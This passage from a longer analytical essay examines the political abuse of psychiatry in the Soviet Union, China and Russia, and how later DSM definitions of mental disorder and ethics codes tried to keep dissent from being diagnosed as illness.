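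Officials who wanted to avoid embarrassment would have released the least convincing patients first and kept those whose illness was obvious. If they did, the count of five healthy people among the 15 still in hospital understates how many were there when the Americans asked for them. None of the former patients was psychotic, which fits this explanation.

The examiners knew that they were meeting suspected victims, and a State Department official led the delegation. A stricter experiment would have mixed these patients with others whose diagnoses nobody disputed, without telling the examiners which was which. Still, the examiners agreed with the Soviet doctors about nine people, which a team determined to embarrass the Soviet government would have been unlikely to do.

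The examiners could not settle what should count as illness. They used American and international criteria, while Soviet doctors could diagnose sluggish schizophrenia without any psychosis. A Soviet doctor could have watched every videotape, agreed that the patients were calm, logical and free of hallucinations, and still kept his diagnoses. To challenge him, the Americans had to look at what he had counted as symptoms.

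### Hyperdiagnosis and the Soviet reply

The delegation concluded that Soviet psychiatrists practised "hyperdiagnosis", stretching diagnostic categories to cover normal behaviour. Psychiatric News' *‘Hyperdiagnosis’ Found Pervasive* gives two examples from the delegation's report, both recorded as signs of psychopathy, a personality disorder. One was "unitary activity", a high level of commitment to a single cause such as political reform. The other was "failure to adapt to society", which a doctor had found in a man who could not live in society "without being subjected to arrest for his behavior", so the arrests themselves counted as a symptom.

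William Carpenter, one of the examiners, best remembered a robust man in his fifties who had suffered badly from antipsychotic drugs in hospital. The man talked freely and assertively, and Carpenter thought he might be slightly hypomanic or grandiose, but also that he might have made a charismatic political leader. Carpenter could leave open whether the man's manner was a symptom, because neither answer would have justified locking him up.

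Hyperdiagnosis also affected people who were not politically active. Some patients who approached the Americans on the wards turned out to be sane men who had committed ordinary crimes and belonged in a labour camp. The KGB had no obvious reason to have a common thief declared insane, so these cases suggest that the diagnostic categories were too broad even when nobody was trying to silence the patient.

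Soviet psychiatric leaders also used the term "hyperdiagnosis", but in their own defence. Reddaway told the commission that they either denied any abuse or admitted to a few accidental "hyperdiagnoses" by overcautious doctors, which they said new laws had now made impossible. The Soviet leaders used the term to claim that nobody had done wrong on purpose, while the Americans used it to describe how far the diagnostic categories had stretched and left open what the doctors had known.

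The Foreign Ministry, not psychiatrists, gave the first official reply to the delegation's report. It accepted many of the findings but denied that political abuse had been deliberate or systemic. It also said the government was drafting limits on drugs such as sulfazin, and suggested that the Americans had wrongly taken every patient at his word.

The American team could have been misled, because a former patient has good reason to seem well in front of a foreign psychiatrist, and someone with delusions may hide them for an hour. The team therefore read the records and spoke to relatives. It also diagnosed severe psychosis in nine patients, which would have been unlikely if it had taken them at their word.

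Other Soviet officials were less open. Two days before the Americans presented their findings in July, the health minister, Yevgeny Chazov, told the Soviet parliament that foreign delegations had been unable to name anyone held in a mental hospital for his beliefs. In October the official psychiatric society admitted more than it had before. It told the World Psychiatric Association that "previous political conditions" had created an environment in which abuse occurred, wording that did not blame any psychiatrist. The association then readmitted the society conditionally.

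### Did the psychiatrists believe it?

*Glasnost in Psychiatry*, a Los Angeles Times essay published in September 1989, argued from the American findings that many of the doctors had not been lying. A significant number of the healthy patients had entered hospital in 1987 or 1988, when Soviet newspapers were already attacking psychiatry and Gorbachev was trying to avoid bad publicity abroad. A psychiatrist who knew that a dissident was well had little to gain by confining him and could expect serious trouble if the case became known. The psychiatrists who handled such cases were not known for taking risks. On this view, the best explanation is that they thought the dissidents were ill.

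The author saw the invitation to the Americans as further support. He or she reasoned that the Foreign Ministry would surely have asked Soviet psychiatrists beforehand whether the visit might embarrass the country, and that they must have replied that no healthy dissidents were in hospital. This part of the argument is weak. Reddaway says the psychiatric leaders had no choice about the visit. If they were confident in their diagnoses, it is also hard to see why 17 patients went home before the examiners could see them in hospital.

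The essay is more persuasive on how a doctor could come to hold such a belief. KGB officers and psychiatrists shared the layman's suspicion that anyone who protested openly must be mad, and the psychiatrists had a routine diagnosis for such people. Once this diagnosis was in a patient's file, later doctors tended to assume he was still ill. The author expected such diagnoses to become rarer as people got used to dissent, and to return quickly if Gorbachev fell. If this is right, whether a protester seemed mentally ill depended partly on how many other people were protesting.

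The case of Yuri Sobolev, who had once run a timber yard, is a counterexample to the argument from risk, which assumes that a local psychiatrist feared foreign newspapers more than the officials in his own district. In early 1989, at an election meeting in the Ulyanovsk region, Sobolev expressed ideas that the local party secretary considered undesirable. The secretary telephoned a deputy police chief and said that Sobolev must be "taken out of circulation". The police chief telephoned a psychiatrist, V. F. Kamalov, who ordered Sobolev into hospital without ever having seen him. When a journalist from the government newspaper *Izvestiya* asked about it, Kamalov replied, "What's one to do, if one's given an order?"

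Kamalov cannot have sincerely believed in a diagnosis of a man he had not examined. He also had no reason to fear foreign publicity, because nobody in the West had heard of Sobolev. Reddaway suspected that Moscow had secretly told local authorities to avoid criminal proceedings in political cases and to release people if the news got out. Ilchenko's case would fit such a policy. His name was already on record in the West from an earlier confinement. The local authorities had apparently overlooked this, and they released him as soon as the Americans had examined him.

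Psychiatrists' wish to protect themselves could also keep a healthy person in hospital. A 1988 decree made it a crime to hospitalise a sane person against his will, so a psychiatrist who admitted that a patient had never been ill might be confessing to a serious wrong. He could avoid accusing himself by saying that the patient had recovered. Announcing a sudden cure would therefore have appealed to cynical doctors as well as to those who had changed their minds.

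Van Voren's distinction between sincere ordinary psychiatrists and cynical leaders explains much of this. His article on Smulevich describes a small group of "nomenklatura psychiatrists", who owed their posts to the Communist Party and monopolised contact with the outside world. If these leaders kept other doctors from foreign colleagues and journals, they helped to keep those doctors sincere.

The leaders of Soviet psychiatry certainly misled people in 1989. At a public meeting in November, officials of the Serbsky Institute denied knowing about Sergei Kuznetsov, a journalist from Sverdlovsk whom police had arrested for slander, although the institute had held him for more than a month. But its doctors had found him fit to stand trial, so at least by then they were not diagnosing every critic as mentally ill. An official who lies about a patient may still have examined him honestly, so it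 is hard to infer what psychiatrists believed from what they told the public.

Some doctors knew the practice was wrong but feared being punished as open critics had been. Schacht describes local police and KGB officers suggesting diagnoses to them. Reddaway was less forgiving, because many Soviet psychiatrists in the same position had found quiet ways to avoid taking part that required no heroism.

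Richard Bonnie, a member of the delegation, emphasised how the profession worked rather than what individual doctors believed. Years later he told Psychiatric News that the "deformed nature" of the Soviet profession, which had no organisations independent of the state, helped explain why the state could manipulate it so easily. The delegation had warned in its report that an elastic idea of mental disorder, combined with an equally broad idea of social danger, would predictably put more people in hospital as a means of social control. Soviet law treated any crime as socially dangerous, and courts treated political crimes as especially so. So a psychiatrist and a judge could each apply their rules honestly and together confine a healthy person who had hurt nobody.

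The evidence is mixed on whether Soviet psychiatrists believed their own diagnoses. The leaders knew enough to deceive foreigners, and Kamalov did not ask whether his patient was ill. But psychiatrists also applied the same diagnostic categories to thieves and anxious patients, which is hard to explain unless many of them believed in those categories.

### Why honest mistakes lasted longer

A dishonest diagnosis is easier to expose than a sincere one because the psychiatrist knows something that he leaves out of the file. Sobolev's confinement began with two telephone calls between three people, and the police chief and the psychiatrist both told the journalist what had happened. A psychiatrist who believes his diagnosis has no such secret to reveal. His notes describe what he thinks he saw, so anyone who searches them for inconsistencies will conclude that he was conscientious.

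A second opinion may not correct a wrong diagnosis. Suppose two doctors have both learned that devotion to a single cause is a sign of schizophrenia. They separately examine a hundred healthy campaigners and agree that 95 of them are ill. An inspector who checked only whether the doctors agreed would judge their diagnoses reliable, though they are wrong about all 95. Semyon Gluzman told the American team that psychiatrists outside Moscow were too poorly trained to question a diagnosis that came from the capital.

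Officials who abuse psychiatry deliberately also respond to pressure. Human Rights Watch estimates that the authorities quietly released about 70 activists from psychiatric detention in 1986 and 1987, and another 30 to 40 political prisoners in 1988 and 1989, around the time of the American visit. Officials who were using hospitals to avoid trouble had reason to stop once the hospitals caused them more trouble than the dissidents did. But a doctor who thinks his patient is ill will see such pressure as a demand to abandon the patient. When a Soviet journalist asked Alexander Churkin, the Health Ministry's chief psychiatrist, what would happen if the Americans disagreed with a diagnosis, he said that their opinion "will not change the subsequent treatment of the patient". Reddaway thought this arrogant, but a good doctor might say the same about a patient he was sure was psychotic.

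Dishonest people can exploit an honest doctor whose diagnostic categories are too broad. Human Rights Watch describes ordinary Soviet citizens who were hospitalized because a boss or spouse wanted to be rid of them. The boss could truthfully report that an employee never stopped complaining, and a psychiatrist who had learned to regard endless complaints as a symptom could then diagnose and hospitalize the employee in good faith.

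A narrower definition of illness would have protected many of the patients, but it would not have stopped Kamalov. Carpenter thought Soviet officials could have labelled dissidents mentally ill with any diagnostic manual, including the American one, because no manual prevents a doctor from deliberately misapplying it. Correcting sincere doctors required examiners who had learned psychiatry elsewhere and had access to the patients. Examining 27 people took a delegation of 26 and more than a year of negotiations between the two governments. Within a few months, four of the five healthy patients the delegation had found in hospital were free, and the authorities had moved the fifth from a special psychiatric hospital to an ordinary one.

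## China's police hospitals and Russia after the Soviet Union

Political abuse of psychiatry nearly ended in Russia after the Soviet Union broke up in 1991. A 1992 law required a judge's approval to keep a patient in hospital against his will. But a criminal court could still find a defendant not criminally responsible and order treatment with no fixed end, as the court in Tashkent had done with Grigorenko.

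A Moscow court used this power against Mikhail Kosenko. Police arrested him in 2012, after clashes at a demonstration on Bolotnaya Square, and accused him of joining a riot and attacking a policeman. The policeman told the court he did not recognise Kosenko. Kosenko had lived at home for years with a mild psychiatric disorder, for which he took medicine. Experts from the Serbsky Institute diagnosed paranoid schizophrenia and called him dangerous, and in October 2013 the court sent him to a psychiatric hospital, which he left the following summer. Because he had a psychiatric history, his defenders could not simply say he was well and had to argue that he was harmless, which depended largely on whether he had hit anyone.

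In March 2022, days after invading Ukraine, Russia made it a crime to spread deliberately false information about its army. Police in St Petersburg arrested Viktoria Petrova that May over posts against the war, and in December 2023 a court ordered compulsory treatment for her. As in Grigorenko's case, the finding that she was not criminally responsible meant that nobody had to show she disbelieved what she wrote. Such cases become known mainly when a lawyer or relative speaks publicly, so any count is likely to miss defendants who had neither.

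The Communist Party stayed in power in China, so no new government opened the files. The best evidence comes from what Chinese psychiatrists published for one another.

### Hospitals run by the police

China's ankang ("peace and health") hospitals are secure facilities for mentally ill offenders. Munro (2000) reports in *Judicial Psychiatry in China and its Political Abuses* that a few had existed since at least the 1960s and that the government decided in 1987 to build a national network. By 2000 there were twenty. The Ministry of Public Security, which controls the police, runs them, much as the Soviet Interior Ministry ran the special psychiatric hospitals.

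A dissenter usually reached an ankang hospital after an arrest. The police asked psychiatrists whether he was responsible for what he had done. If they found that he was, he could expect prison, because courts almost never acquitted anyone of a political crime. Otherwise, he was usually sent to hospital indefinitely. The authorities reasoned that his act was still dangerous to society, whatever his state of mind, and that society needed protection from a repetition.

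Most countries allow doctors to detain mentally ill people who may injure themselves or others. The Chinese test of "social dangerousness" also covered people whom the government considered a political threat to "social order". A 1992 Chinese textbook of forensic psychiatry estimated that about 400,000 of the three million mentally ill people in six provinces were a direct danger to society. A test of danger can protect patients if it makes the authorities prove some harm apart from the illness, but not if the harm is that other people might hear what the patient thinks.

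Wang Wanxing, a worker in Beijing, unfurled a banner for human rights and democracy in Tiananmen Square in June 1992, three years after the army crushed the protests there. Police psychiatrists diagnosed him with a paranoid psychosis. When a United Nations investigator asked about him, the government replied that some of his actions were "governed by wishful thinking". Anyone who campaigned for democracy in China in 1992 was hoping for something unlikely, so that description would fit a healthy campaigner as well as a sick one. The investigator had also heard that officials pressed Wang's wife to confirm in writing that he was ill, telling her this would get him home sooner.

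He came home in early 1999, almost seven years later. That November he announced a press conference about his time in hospital, and the police took him back there. In 2005 the authorities let him leave for Germany, where two Dutch psychiatrists examined him and found no mental disorder that could have justified his detention. Few other Chinese cases have had an independent examination.

### What Munro found in the journals

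Robin Munro, who had followed human rights in China since 1979, came across the subject by chance. Late in 1989 he read an article in a Chinese legal textbook about a group of detainees whom psychiatrists had examined. The article said that about 12 per cent were "political cases". He began to search psychiatric journals, textbooks and legal studies for the phrase, and found it dozens of times, often with percentages. The publications were legal, but they had tiny print runs and only a few libraries held them. Munro describes the search in *Political Psychiatry in Post-Mao China and its Origins in the Cultural Revolution* (2002).

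Munro's largest set of figures comes from Jia Yicheng, China's senior forensic psychiatrist, who combined twelve local studies from a national conference in June 1987. Munro also counted cases in ten psychiatric journals and quotes three psychiatrists at the ankang hospital in Hangzhou on admissions to their hospital.

| Group | People | Political cases |
|---|---|---|
| Jia's survey, 1950s to 1976 | 5,680 examined | 1,562 (27.5%) |
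| Jia's survey, 1981 to 1986 | 2,019 examined | 59 (2.9%) |
| Ten journals, 1976 to 1995 | Nearly 4,000 examined | 3.8% |
| Hangzhou ankang hospital, 1978 to 1989 | About 525 admitted | 41 (7.8%) |

Jia blamed the first figure on the Cultural Revolution, Mao Zedong's campaign of 1966 to 1976 against supposed enemies of communism, and on the extreme politics that led up to it. In 1998 he wrote that practices similar to the Soviet ones had occurred "in certain parts of China". He is hard to dismiss as a hostile witness. In 1964, during a dispute between China and the Soviet Union, the Chinese Communist Party newspaper *People's Daily* had accused the Soviets of declaring their critics mentally ill and throwing them into asylums.

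But the percentages do not show how many healthy people went to hospital. Most of them count everyone whom the police sent for examination on a political charge. Some were healthy dissidents, others had shouted or written something criminal because they were ill, and a few were presumably found sane and went to prison. The percentage also falls if the police send more thieves and murderers for examination but the same number of dissidents. Munro openly acknowledges the first problem and takes no position on how many of the detainees were ill. He objects to their being arrested at all, since most had only expressed an opinion.

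During the Cultural Revolution, a diagnosis may even have protected some people. *Abuses of Law and Psychiatry in China* describes how officials denied that mental illness was real and prescribed the study of Mao's works. They sent patients with political delusions from hospitals to prisons and labour camps as counter-revolutionaries. A doctor who persuaded the police that such a person was ill might have spared him this punishment. Munro accepts that there were many such people, and adds that the political campaigns had driven some of them mad.

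He also thinks the rate of political cases was much higher in China than in the Soviet Union until the early 1990s. This comparison is weak because, as he points out, nobody found statistics of this kind in the Soviet literature. The usual Soviet estimate, a third, is a share of political prisoners, not of the people psychiatrists examined.

The Hangzhou figures are small but more revealing, because they record admissions and give some years separately. Political cases made up 17.1 per cent of admissions in 1978 and 14.6 per cent in 1989, about twice the average for the period. In 1978 people in Beijing put up posters calling for democracy on the Democracy Wall, and in 1989 students occupied Tiananmen Square. Schizophrenia does not become more common in years of protest, so the extra patients ended up in a police hospital because of the year's politics, even if some of them were ill and got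 carried away by events.

Munro estimated from the ten journals that police nationwide had referred at least 3,000 political cases for examination over a decade, and that most of these people then spent some time in forced psychiatric custody. The journals contain only about 150 such cases, so the accuracy of the national estimate depends on how well a few published samples represent ordinary practice.

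### Signing one's own name

The textbooks show more clearly than the statistics how psychiatrists made the diagnosis. A 1994 textbook divides paranoid psychosis into "litigious mania", in which people feel persecuted and keep complaining, and "political mania", in which they study politics avidly, develop their own theories and try to spread them by every means possible. Its example of political mania is a middle-aged man who quit his job to research "modern humanism" and sent long manuscripts to newspapers and the Academy of Social Sciences. When nobody would print them, he asked some foreigners to publish them abroad. According to the textbook, others sometimes see such people as political dissidents.

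Another case concerns Zhu, a 57-year-old retired coal miner who wrote about politics and sent his work to journals. According to the report on him, he spoke logically, behaved politely and led an orderly life. The psychiatrists still diagnosed a paranoid psychosis, on the grounds that his theories were confused and conflicted with party principles. They also wrote that his views were "incompatible with his status, position, qualifications, and learning", which suggests that they might have judged a professor with the same theory healthy.

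Zhu always signed his name, which Chinese psychiatrists regarded as a further sign of illness. They often remarked that people who signed protest posters and then did not run away lacked any instinct for self-preservation. In conclusions published by Human Rights Watch, Munro suggests that such behaviour really did baffle the police, who expected a true enemy of the party to work in secret and deny everything when caught. To them, a man who signed his poster and admitted it therefore seemed mad, while one who hid his identity seemed sane and went to prison. Soviet laypeople had reasoned the same way about protesters in Red Square.

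The same conclusions suggest one reason political cases fell after the 1980s. In 1982 the government removed the constitutional right to put up posters, and younger Chinese people no longer thought of protesting this way. If fewer people put up posters, psychiatrists would see fewer such cases, even without changing how they judged them.

### The case against a Soviet-style system

Alan Stone, who had helped to examine Grigorenko in 1979, was Munro's sharpest critic. In *Psychiatrists on the Side of the Angels*, Stone (2002) objects that Munro treated textbooks and articles as official policy merely because the authorities had allowed their publication. He also thinks Munro combined studies whose samples were too different to pool. China had few psychiatrists in the period and hardly any forensic specialists. The police made the decisions, and Shanghai's rules on confining the criminally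 insane gave the courts no visible part in them. Stone concludes that the term "judicial psychiatry" makes little sense there. This is a fair criticism of Munro's title, but detainees are hardly safer if the police can commit them without a court.

Stone also defends the textbooks. Delusions take their content from the patient's society, and a hospital in Washington had so many patients preoccupied with the president that it called them "White House cases". A Chinese psychiatrist will likewise meet people who wrongly believe that the party is persecuting them. That may well explain many of the political cases in the journals, but it does not explain Zhu's case, in which doctors recorded no sign of illness apart from his opinions and his lack of education.

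Sing Lee and Arthur Kleinman, psychiatrists who had done research in China, made a broader charge in the same journal, that Munro relied "entirely on indirect accounts and unconfirmed sources that are clearly biased". Munro answered that most of his evidence came from Chinese psychiatrists' own publications, and that Lee and Kleinman had replied almost only to what he said about Falun Gong. He is right about the publications, but his critics had a better case on Falun Gong, because most of the reports about it came from the movement's supporters.

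Falun Gong combines exercises and meditation with the teachings of its founder, Li Hongzhi. The government banned it in July 1999. By late 2000 its supporters abroad had details of about 100 followers whom the police had sent to mental hospitals, and estimates of the total went up to 600. The supporters reported that three had died. One follower, a judge, said the hospital staff told him they would see which was stronger, Falun Gong or their medicines.

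Falun Gong's exercises are a form of qigong, which tens of millions of Chinese people practise. Chinese psychiatrists had described breakdowns after qigong long before the ban, so a few hundred real cases in such a large country would not be surprising. But the patients in those earlier studies had apparently come to hospital voluntarily, whereas the police had brought in the Falun Gong followers.

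In one account Stone quotes, a hospital refused to admit a woman who followed Falun Gong, then gave way when officials insisted. A doctor told her family that she was not ill. He said the staff had to medicate her because the police had brought her in, and he feared trouble if she went to Beijing again to appeal for the movement.

Stone treats cases like this one as evidence against Munro's thesis, because police officers pushed patients onto ordinary wards as it suited them, with no trial, forensic psychiatrist or ankang hospital involved. Munro agrees about the wards and calls the practice a return to the arbitrary methods of the Cultural Revolution. They disagree more about what to compare it with than about what happened. The Soviet Union had such cases too. In 1989 a psychiatrist committed Yuri Sobolev on a policeman's telephone call, and that psychiatrist had no more of a system behind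 him than the doctor in this account.

### What the delegation of 2005 could find out

The World Psychiatric Association wanted to send psychiatrists to examine people who said the authorities had wrongly detained them, as the Americans had done in Moscow. The Soviet government had let the Americans in because it wanted something from the West. China had less need to allow such visits, and Stone, in *The Plight of the Falun Gong*, notes that it was able to block investigations by the United Nations Commission on Human Rights. The association settled for cooperation. According to ChinaFile's *China's Psychiatric Terror*, the Chinese Society of Psychiatry, whose own profession was under suspicion, gathered the information on Munro's cases and on more than 200 others that the association had submitted.

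Seven foreign experts, including Stone, met leading Chinese psychiatrists in Beijing in February 2005. In *The China Psychiatry Crisis*, Stone (2005) writes that he now had no doubt that hospitals across China had misdiagnosed and mistreated followers of Falun Gong. China's psychiatric society admitted that doctors had mistaken unusual spiritual beliefs for delusions and had used the diagnosis of qigong psychosis uncritically. Stone still saw no sign that the health or security ministry had ordered this. The use of hospitals varied from province to province, which a central order would not easily explain.

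He thought the reasons lay in the condition of Chinese psychiatry. Only 4,000 of the roughly 14,000 doctors in psychiatric hospitals were qualified psychiatrists, and each hospital trained its own staff. The state had largely stopped funding them, so hospitals had to fill their beds with patients whose families, employers or villages could pay. Meanwhile the government called Falun Gong an "evil cult" and had made practising it a crime. A badly trained doctor could conclude, without instructions from Beijing, that a follower must be ill or that it would be unwise to send her home.

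Stone remained unconvinced that psychiatry was being used against dissidents. His hosts told him that the government did not need psychiatrists to deal with them, and Bin Xie, a forensic psychiatrist in Shanghai, said that in eight years nobody had asked him to assess one. By then, on Munro's figures, political cases were down to a few per cent at most, so one specialist might well have seen none. The visitors also lacked the detailed evidence to explain how Falun Gong followers had ended up in hospital. Unlike the Americans in 1989, they could not question the patients themselves.

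### Complainants without a programme

The official statistics on political cases leave out petitioners and whistleblowers, whom Chinese psychiatrists classified under "litigious mania" or delusions of persecution. A fall in the proportion of political cases therefore did not mean that hospitals were holding fewer people who complained. Munro predicted, in work published by Human Rights Watch, that there would be more of these people because ordinary people were learning that they had rights and would try to use them.

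Xue Jifeng's case shows that such complaints can have little to do with politics. Thousands of people in Zhengzhou, the capital of Henan province, had lost their savings in an investment scheme. Xue accused local party officials of swindling them and tried to take the officials to court. In November 1998 the authorities put him in a mental hospital. More than 2,000 people demonstrated to demand their money back and his release. He later got out. In December 1999, after he tried to hold a meeting of independent trade unionists, the police sent him to an ordinary municipal hospital. Munro cites reports that staff there forced him to take psychiatric drugs and put him in a room with patients who kept him awake at night.

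Soviet psychiatrists could point to a dissident's wish to reform society, but Xue wanted some officials to answer for a fraud. Two thousand people shared his belief about the money, so it was unlikely to be a private delusion, and a court could have checked the accounts. The officials he accused had an obvious motive to have him put away, and they did not need a theory about why a sane person would oppose communism.

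China passed its first national Mental Health Law in October 2012, effective the following May. On paper it should have protected people like Xue. It makes admission voluntary in principle, with exceptions only for people who have a severe mental disorder and have harmed or threatened to harm themselves or others. Patients admitted as a danger to others can ask for a second assessment. A 2012 change to criminal procedure also let courts decide on compulsory treatment and limited it to people who had committed violent acts, which would exclude someone who had only displayed a banner in Tiananmen Square.

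These rules work only if somebody applies them to the person who brings in the patient. In 2016, three years after the law took effect, van Voren wrote that many of the people whom the authorities hospitalised without medical reasons were still petitioners. Relatives can also take someone to hospital, and in 2005 Chinese psychiatrists told Stone's delegation that the family's decision in some sense relieved them of responsibility. *From definition to protection* reports that disputes over people whose families or schools forced them into hospital are increasingly common.

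Luo Wenzhong was a 62-year-old multimillionaire from Hunan province whose son sent him to a psychiatric hospital after they quarrelled over the family's property. For two months Luo insisted that he was not ill and that the medicine was harming him. He killed himself there in August 2023. The son says he commissioned an assessment from a reputable organisation, but the result is not public, so Luo may have been ill. Luo had no quarrel with the state, but he met the same difficulty as Grigorenko when he said he was well.

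Scattered cases like these are harder to stop than a central policy. In 1989 the Soviet government could order its psychiatrists to let the Americans in, and could empty wards before the visit. The Chinese Society of Psychiatry was willing to correct its members' mistakes, but in 2005 only 800 of the 14,000 doctors in psychiatric hospitals were members. A county official who wanted to get rid of a petitioner could look for a doctor outside the society.

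## The rules psychiatry adopted to keep dissent out of diagnosis

A narrower definition of illness might have stopped the sincere Soviet psychiatrists, though not the ones who took orders from the police. American psychiatrists began writing a general definition of mental disorder in the 1970s, partly because of a dispute over whether they had mistaken social disapproval for illness. In the same years the profession adopted a code of ethics and put pressure on its Soviet members. The United Nations later added rules on patients' rights.

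### Deviance and dysfunction

The American definition of mental disorder appears in the Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders (DSM), the American Psychiatric Association's official list of diagnoses. The 1952 and 1968 editions had no definition. In 1973 the psychiatrist Robert Spitzer brokered the removal of homosexuality from the list. The historian Hannah Decker writes in *The six most essential questions in psychiatric diagnosis* that the controversy made him think about what a mental disorder was. He then edited the third edition, published in 1980, which included a definition. *Mental Disorder* (Telles-Correia, Saraiva and Gonçalves, 2018) says this definition had to justify the removal of homosexuality and answer critics who thought psychiatry served social values.

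*Definitions of “Mental Disorder” from DSM-III to DSM-5* (Vacca, Mura and colleagues, 2025) reprints the definitions from all six editions of the DSM since 1980. The 1980 definition said that conflict with society did not by itself make a person ill, and that such deviance "may or may not be commendable". In 1987 the editors added political, religious and sexual deviance as examples and stated an exception. In the current wording, "socially deviant behavior (e.g., political, religious, or sexual)" is not a mental disorder "unless the deviance or conflict results from a dysfunction in the individual".

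The clause needs some exception of this kind, because a man may hand out leaflets when a voice commands him to, and his politics should not prevent a doctor from treating the psychosis. But under the same exception, a doctor who believes he has found a dysfunction can still diagnose a dissenter.

The rest of the definition gives a dissenter little extra protection. From 1987 until 2013, a condition could count as harmful if it raised the risk of "an important loss of freedom". A runaway slave who risked capture or a Soviet protester who risked a labour camp would have met this requirement because of what other people might do to them. The 2013 edition dropped these words, but it also made harm optional by stating only that disorders "usually" involve distress or disability.

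Distress is an unreliable guide to disorder. Alongside its new definition, the 1980 edition listed "ego-dystonic homosexuality", a diagnosis for people who were unhappy about being gay. Aftab, in *Social Misuse of Disorder Designation*, argues that their unhappiness came from values they had absorbed from a society that stigmatised them. They met the definition because they were distressed and some of them sought treatment. The association kept the diagnosis until 1987. Aftab proposes requiring any definition of mental disorder to exclude it. A definition that relied on distress would also include the slaves Cartwright called "sulky and dissatisfied", who had good reason to be unhappy.

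### Wakefield's test

The manual does not explain what a dysfunction is. Jerome Wakefield, an American scholar of social work and psychiatry, tried to fill this gap in two papers in 1992. He defined a disorder as a "harmful dysfunction". First, the condition must cause the person "some harm or deprivation of benefit" by the standards of their culture (quoted in *Defining mental disorder. Exploring the 'natural function' approach*). Second, the harm must come from the failure of some internal mechanism to do what it evolved to do. For example, the heart's function is to pump blood because pumping blood helped our ancestors survive. Wakefield thought that mental mechanisms, such as those for fear or perception, had functions in the same sense.

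Wakefield used drapetomania to argue against the view that a disorder is simply a condition that a society considers bad. On that view, Cartwright was right by the standards of Louisiana in 1851, because slaveholders considered running away bad, and a modern critic could say only that she has different values. Wakefield wanted to be able to say that Cartwright had made a mistake, and his analysis allowed this because no mechanism in the runaway had failed. Human beings did not evolve a mechanism for staying with an owner, and a person with a working mind would be expected to want to get away from someone who whips them.

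The same reasoning protects people with repugnant views. *What is a mental disorder?* (Stein, Palk and Kendler, 2021) accepts that extreme racism may sometimes be a symptom of illness. But it finds little evidence that racism in general, though very harmful, comes from a dysfunction, since people mostly learn it from those around them. The paper concludes that racism calls for education and social measures rather than a diagnosis.

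### Who decides that something has failed

Cartwright believed that slaves who ran away were departing from their God-given nature, and he would not have accepted that he was only expressing slaveholders' values. Snezhnevsky claimed to be tracing the stages of a disease. Either man could have accepted the clause in the DSM and claimed that his patients fell under its exception.

Both were wrong about the facts, as Wakefield can reply. His definition specifies what would make a diagnosis wrong, but a doctor's contemporaries could check a diagnosis against it only if they knew what the relevant part of the mind was for.

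Some critics doubt that this is a purely factual question. Vacca and colleagues summarise an exchange between Wakefield and two such critics, the psychologists Follette and Houts. Follette and Houts argued that function is itself a value concept, because calling something a dysfunction assumes an end state that a creature ought to reach. Wakefield answered that function is determined by natural selection, not by anybody's idea of how a creature should end up. This is a good answer to Cartwright, who took his end state from the Bible.

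Asking whether an evolved function has failed is less helpful for judging a Soviet psychiatrist's diagnosis of a dissident, because the evolutionary history of political behaviour is so uncertain. The psychiatrist could suggest that people who deferred to the powerful were more likely to survive, and that a man who provokes a police state has lost the ability to defer. The dissident could answer that groups did better when somebody objected to a bad leader. Neither has the evidence to settle it, and each will probably prefer the account that suits his politics. Even a known function would not show how much caution or defiance is normal, because natural selection also leaves people very different from one another.

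The 2013 edition made this problem matter more by treating dysfunction, rather than distress or disability, as the main feature of a disorder. Telles-Correia and colleagues warned that psychiatrists might now classify something as a disorder because it counted as a dysfunction under some theory. They described such theories as "easily permeable to moral and social values", and Snezhnevsky's theory was an example.

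In practice, doctors infer a dysfunction from behaviour. Stein and colleagues list the severity, excessiveness, frequency and duration of symptoms as useful signs, though they also want sharper ones. These signs make sense for panic attacks, but the engineer who complains about falsified safety reports would look worse on all four with every letter she sent. Alfonso Troisi calls the manual's definition tautological, because a disorder reflects a dysfunction and a dysfunction defines a disorder. If the only evidence of a dysfunction is the behaviour that somebody objects to, the dysfunction clause gives dissenters no added protection.

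Doctors also seldom apply the general definition to a patient. They use the criteria for the particular diagnosis, and the definition mostly helps the manual's editors decide which diagnoses to include. Bergner and Bunford argue that a doctor who took the definition literally could hardly diagnose anybody, because they would have to establish the underlying dysfunction each time.

A change in the fourth edition shows what can happen when the criteria no longer match the definition. The editors added the word "behaviors" to the criteria for paraphilias, which are disorders of sexual desire. Michael First and Allen Frances, who had both worked on that edition, later reported that some forensic evaluators took this to mean that a sexual offence was enough for a diagnosis, although the clause about sexual deviance was in the same book. Unlike Soviet dissidents, these offenders had harmed other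 people, but an evaluator who reasoned from the offence alone was treating a crime as a symptom, much like the Soviet doctor who cited a man's arrests. Aftab concludes that a defence based on dysfunction "offers very little protection in practice".

The clause helps in flagrant cases because it makes a doctor name something wrong with a dissenter besides his dissent. A doctor who makes a diagnosis without doing so has plainly broken the rule. The psychiatrists who diagnosed the Chinese miner Zhu would have had trouble satisfying the clause, since they recorded that he was logical, polite and orderly, and then objected that his theories conflicted with party principles. Snezhnevsky would have found it much easier to satisfy because he had a theory and a long list of symptoms.

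### A syndrome for the president's opponents

Two bills introduced by American legislators in 2025 are an easy test of these rules. Both concerned "Trump derangement syndrome", a political insult that supporters of President Donald Trump use for critics whose hostility to him they consider irrational. In March, Republican state senators in Minnesota introduced a bill to add it to the state's legal definition of mental illness. They described it as a sudden paranoia in otherwise normal people, in reaction to Trump's policies and presidencies, and listed intense verbal hostility towards him among its signs. In May, Warren Davidson, a Republican congressman from Ohio, introduced a federal bill to direct the National Institutes of Health to study the supposed syndrome. Both bills went to committees, and neither had become law by the end of the year.

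The Minnesota proposal clearly fails the DSM's test. It makes a political attitude the illness and describes the people as otherwise normal, which rules out the one claim that could bring them under the exception. Its sponsors may have meant it mainly as a provocation, but they did not need psychiatrists to agree. A legislature can write its own definition of mental illness into law, and the DSM's clause binds only those who choose to use the manual.

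Davidson's bill would be harder to rule out because it only asked for research into the causes and effects of the supposed syndrome and did not declare anyone ill. But researchers who set out to find what is wrong with one side's voters could well find something, such as higher anxiety, and a sympathetic doctor might then call it a dysfunction.

### From Hawaii to the United Nations

Psychiatrists had meanwhile tried to regulate what doctors did with a diagnosis. The World Psychiatric Association rejected a proposal for an ethics committee at its 1971 congress in Mexico City. Two years later, under American pressure, it set up a working party of three Scandinavians, whom both sides in the Cold War could accept as neutral. One of them, the Swede Clarence Blomquist, drafted a code. *Politicization of psychiatry and the improvement of ethical standards in the 1970s* describes him as the only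 university professor of medical ethics in the world at the time. He tried to balance the European tradition, in which the doctor decides what is good for the patient, with the American emphasis on the patient's rights.

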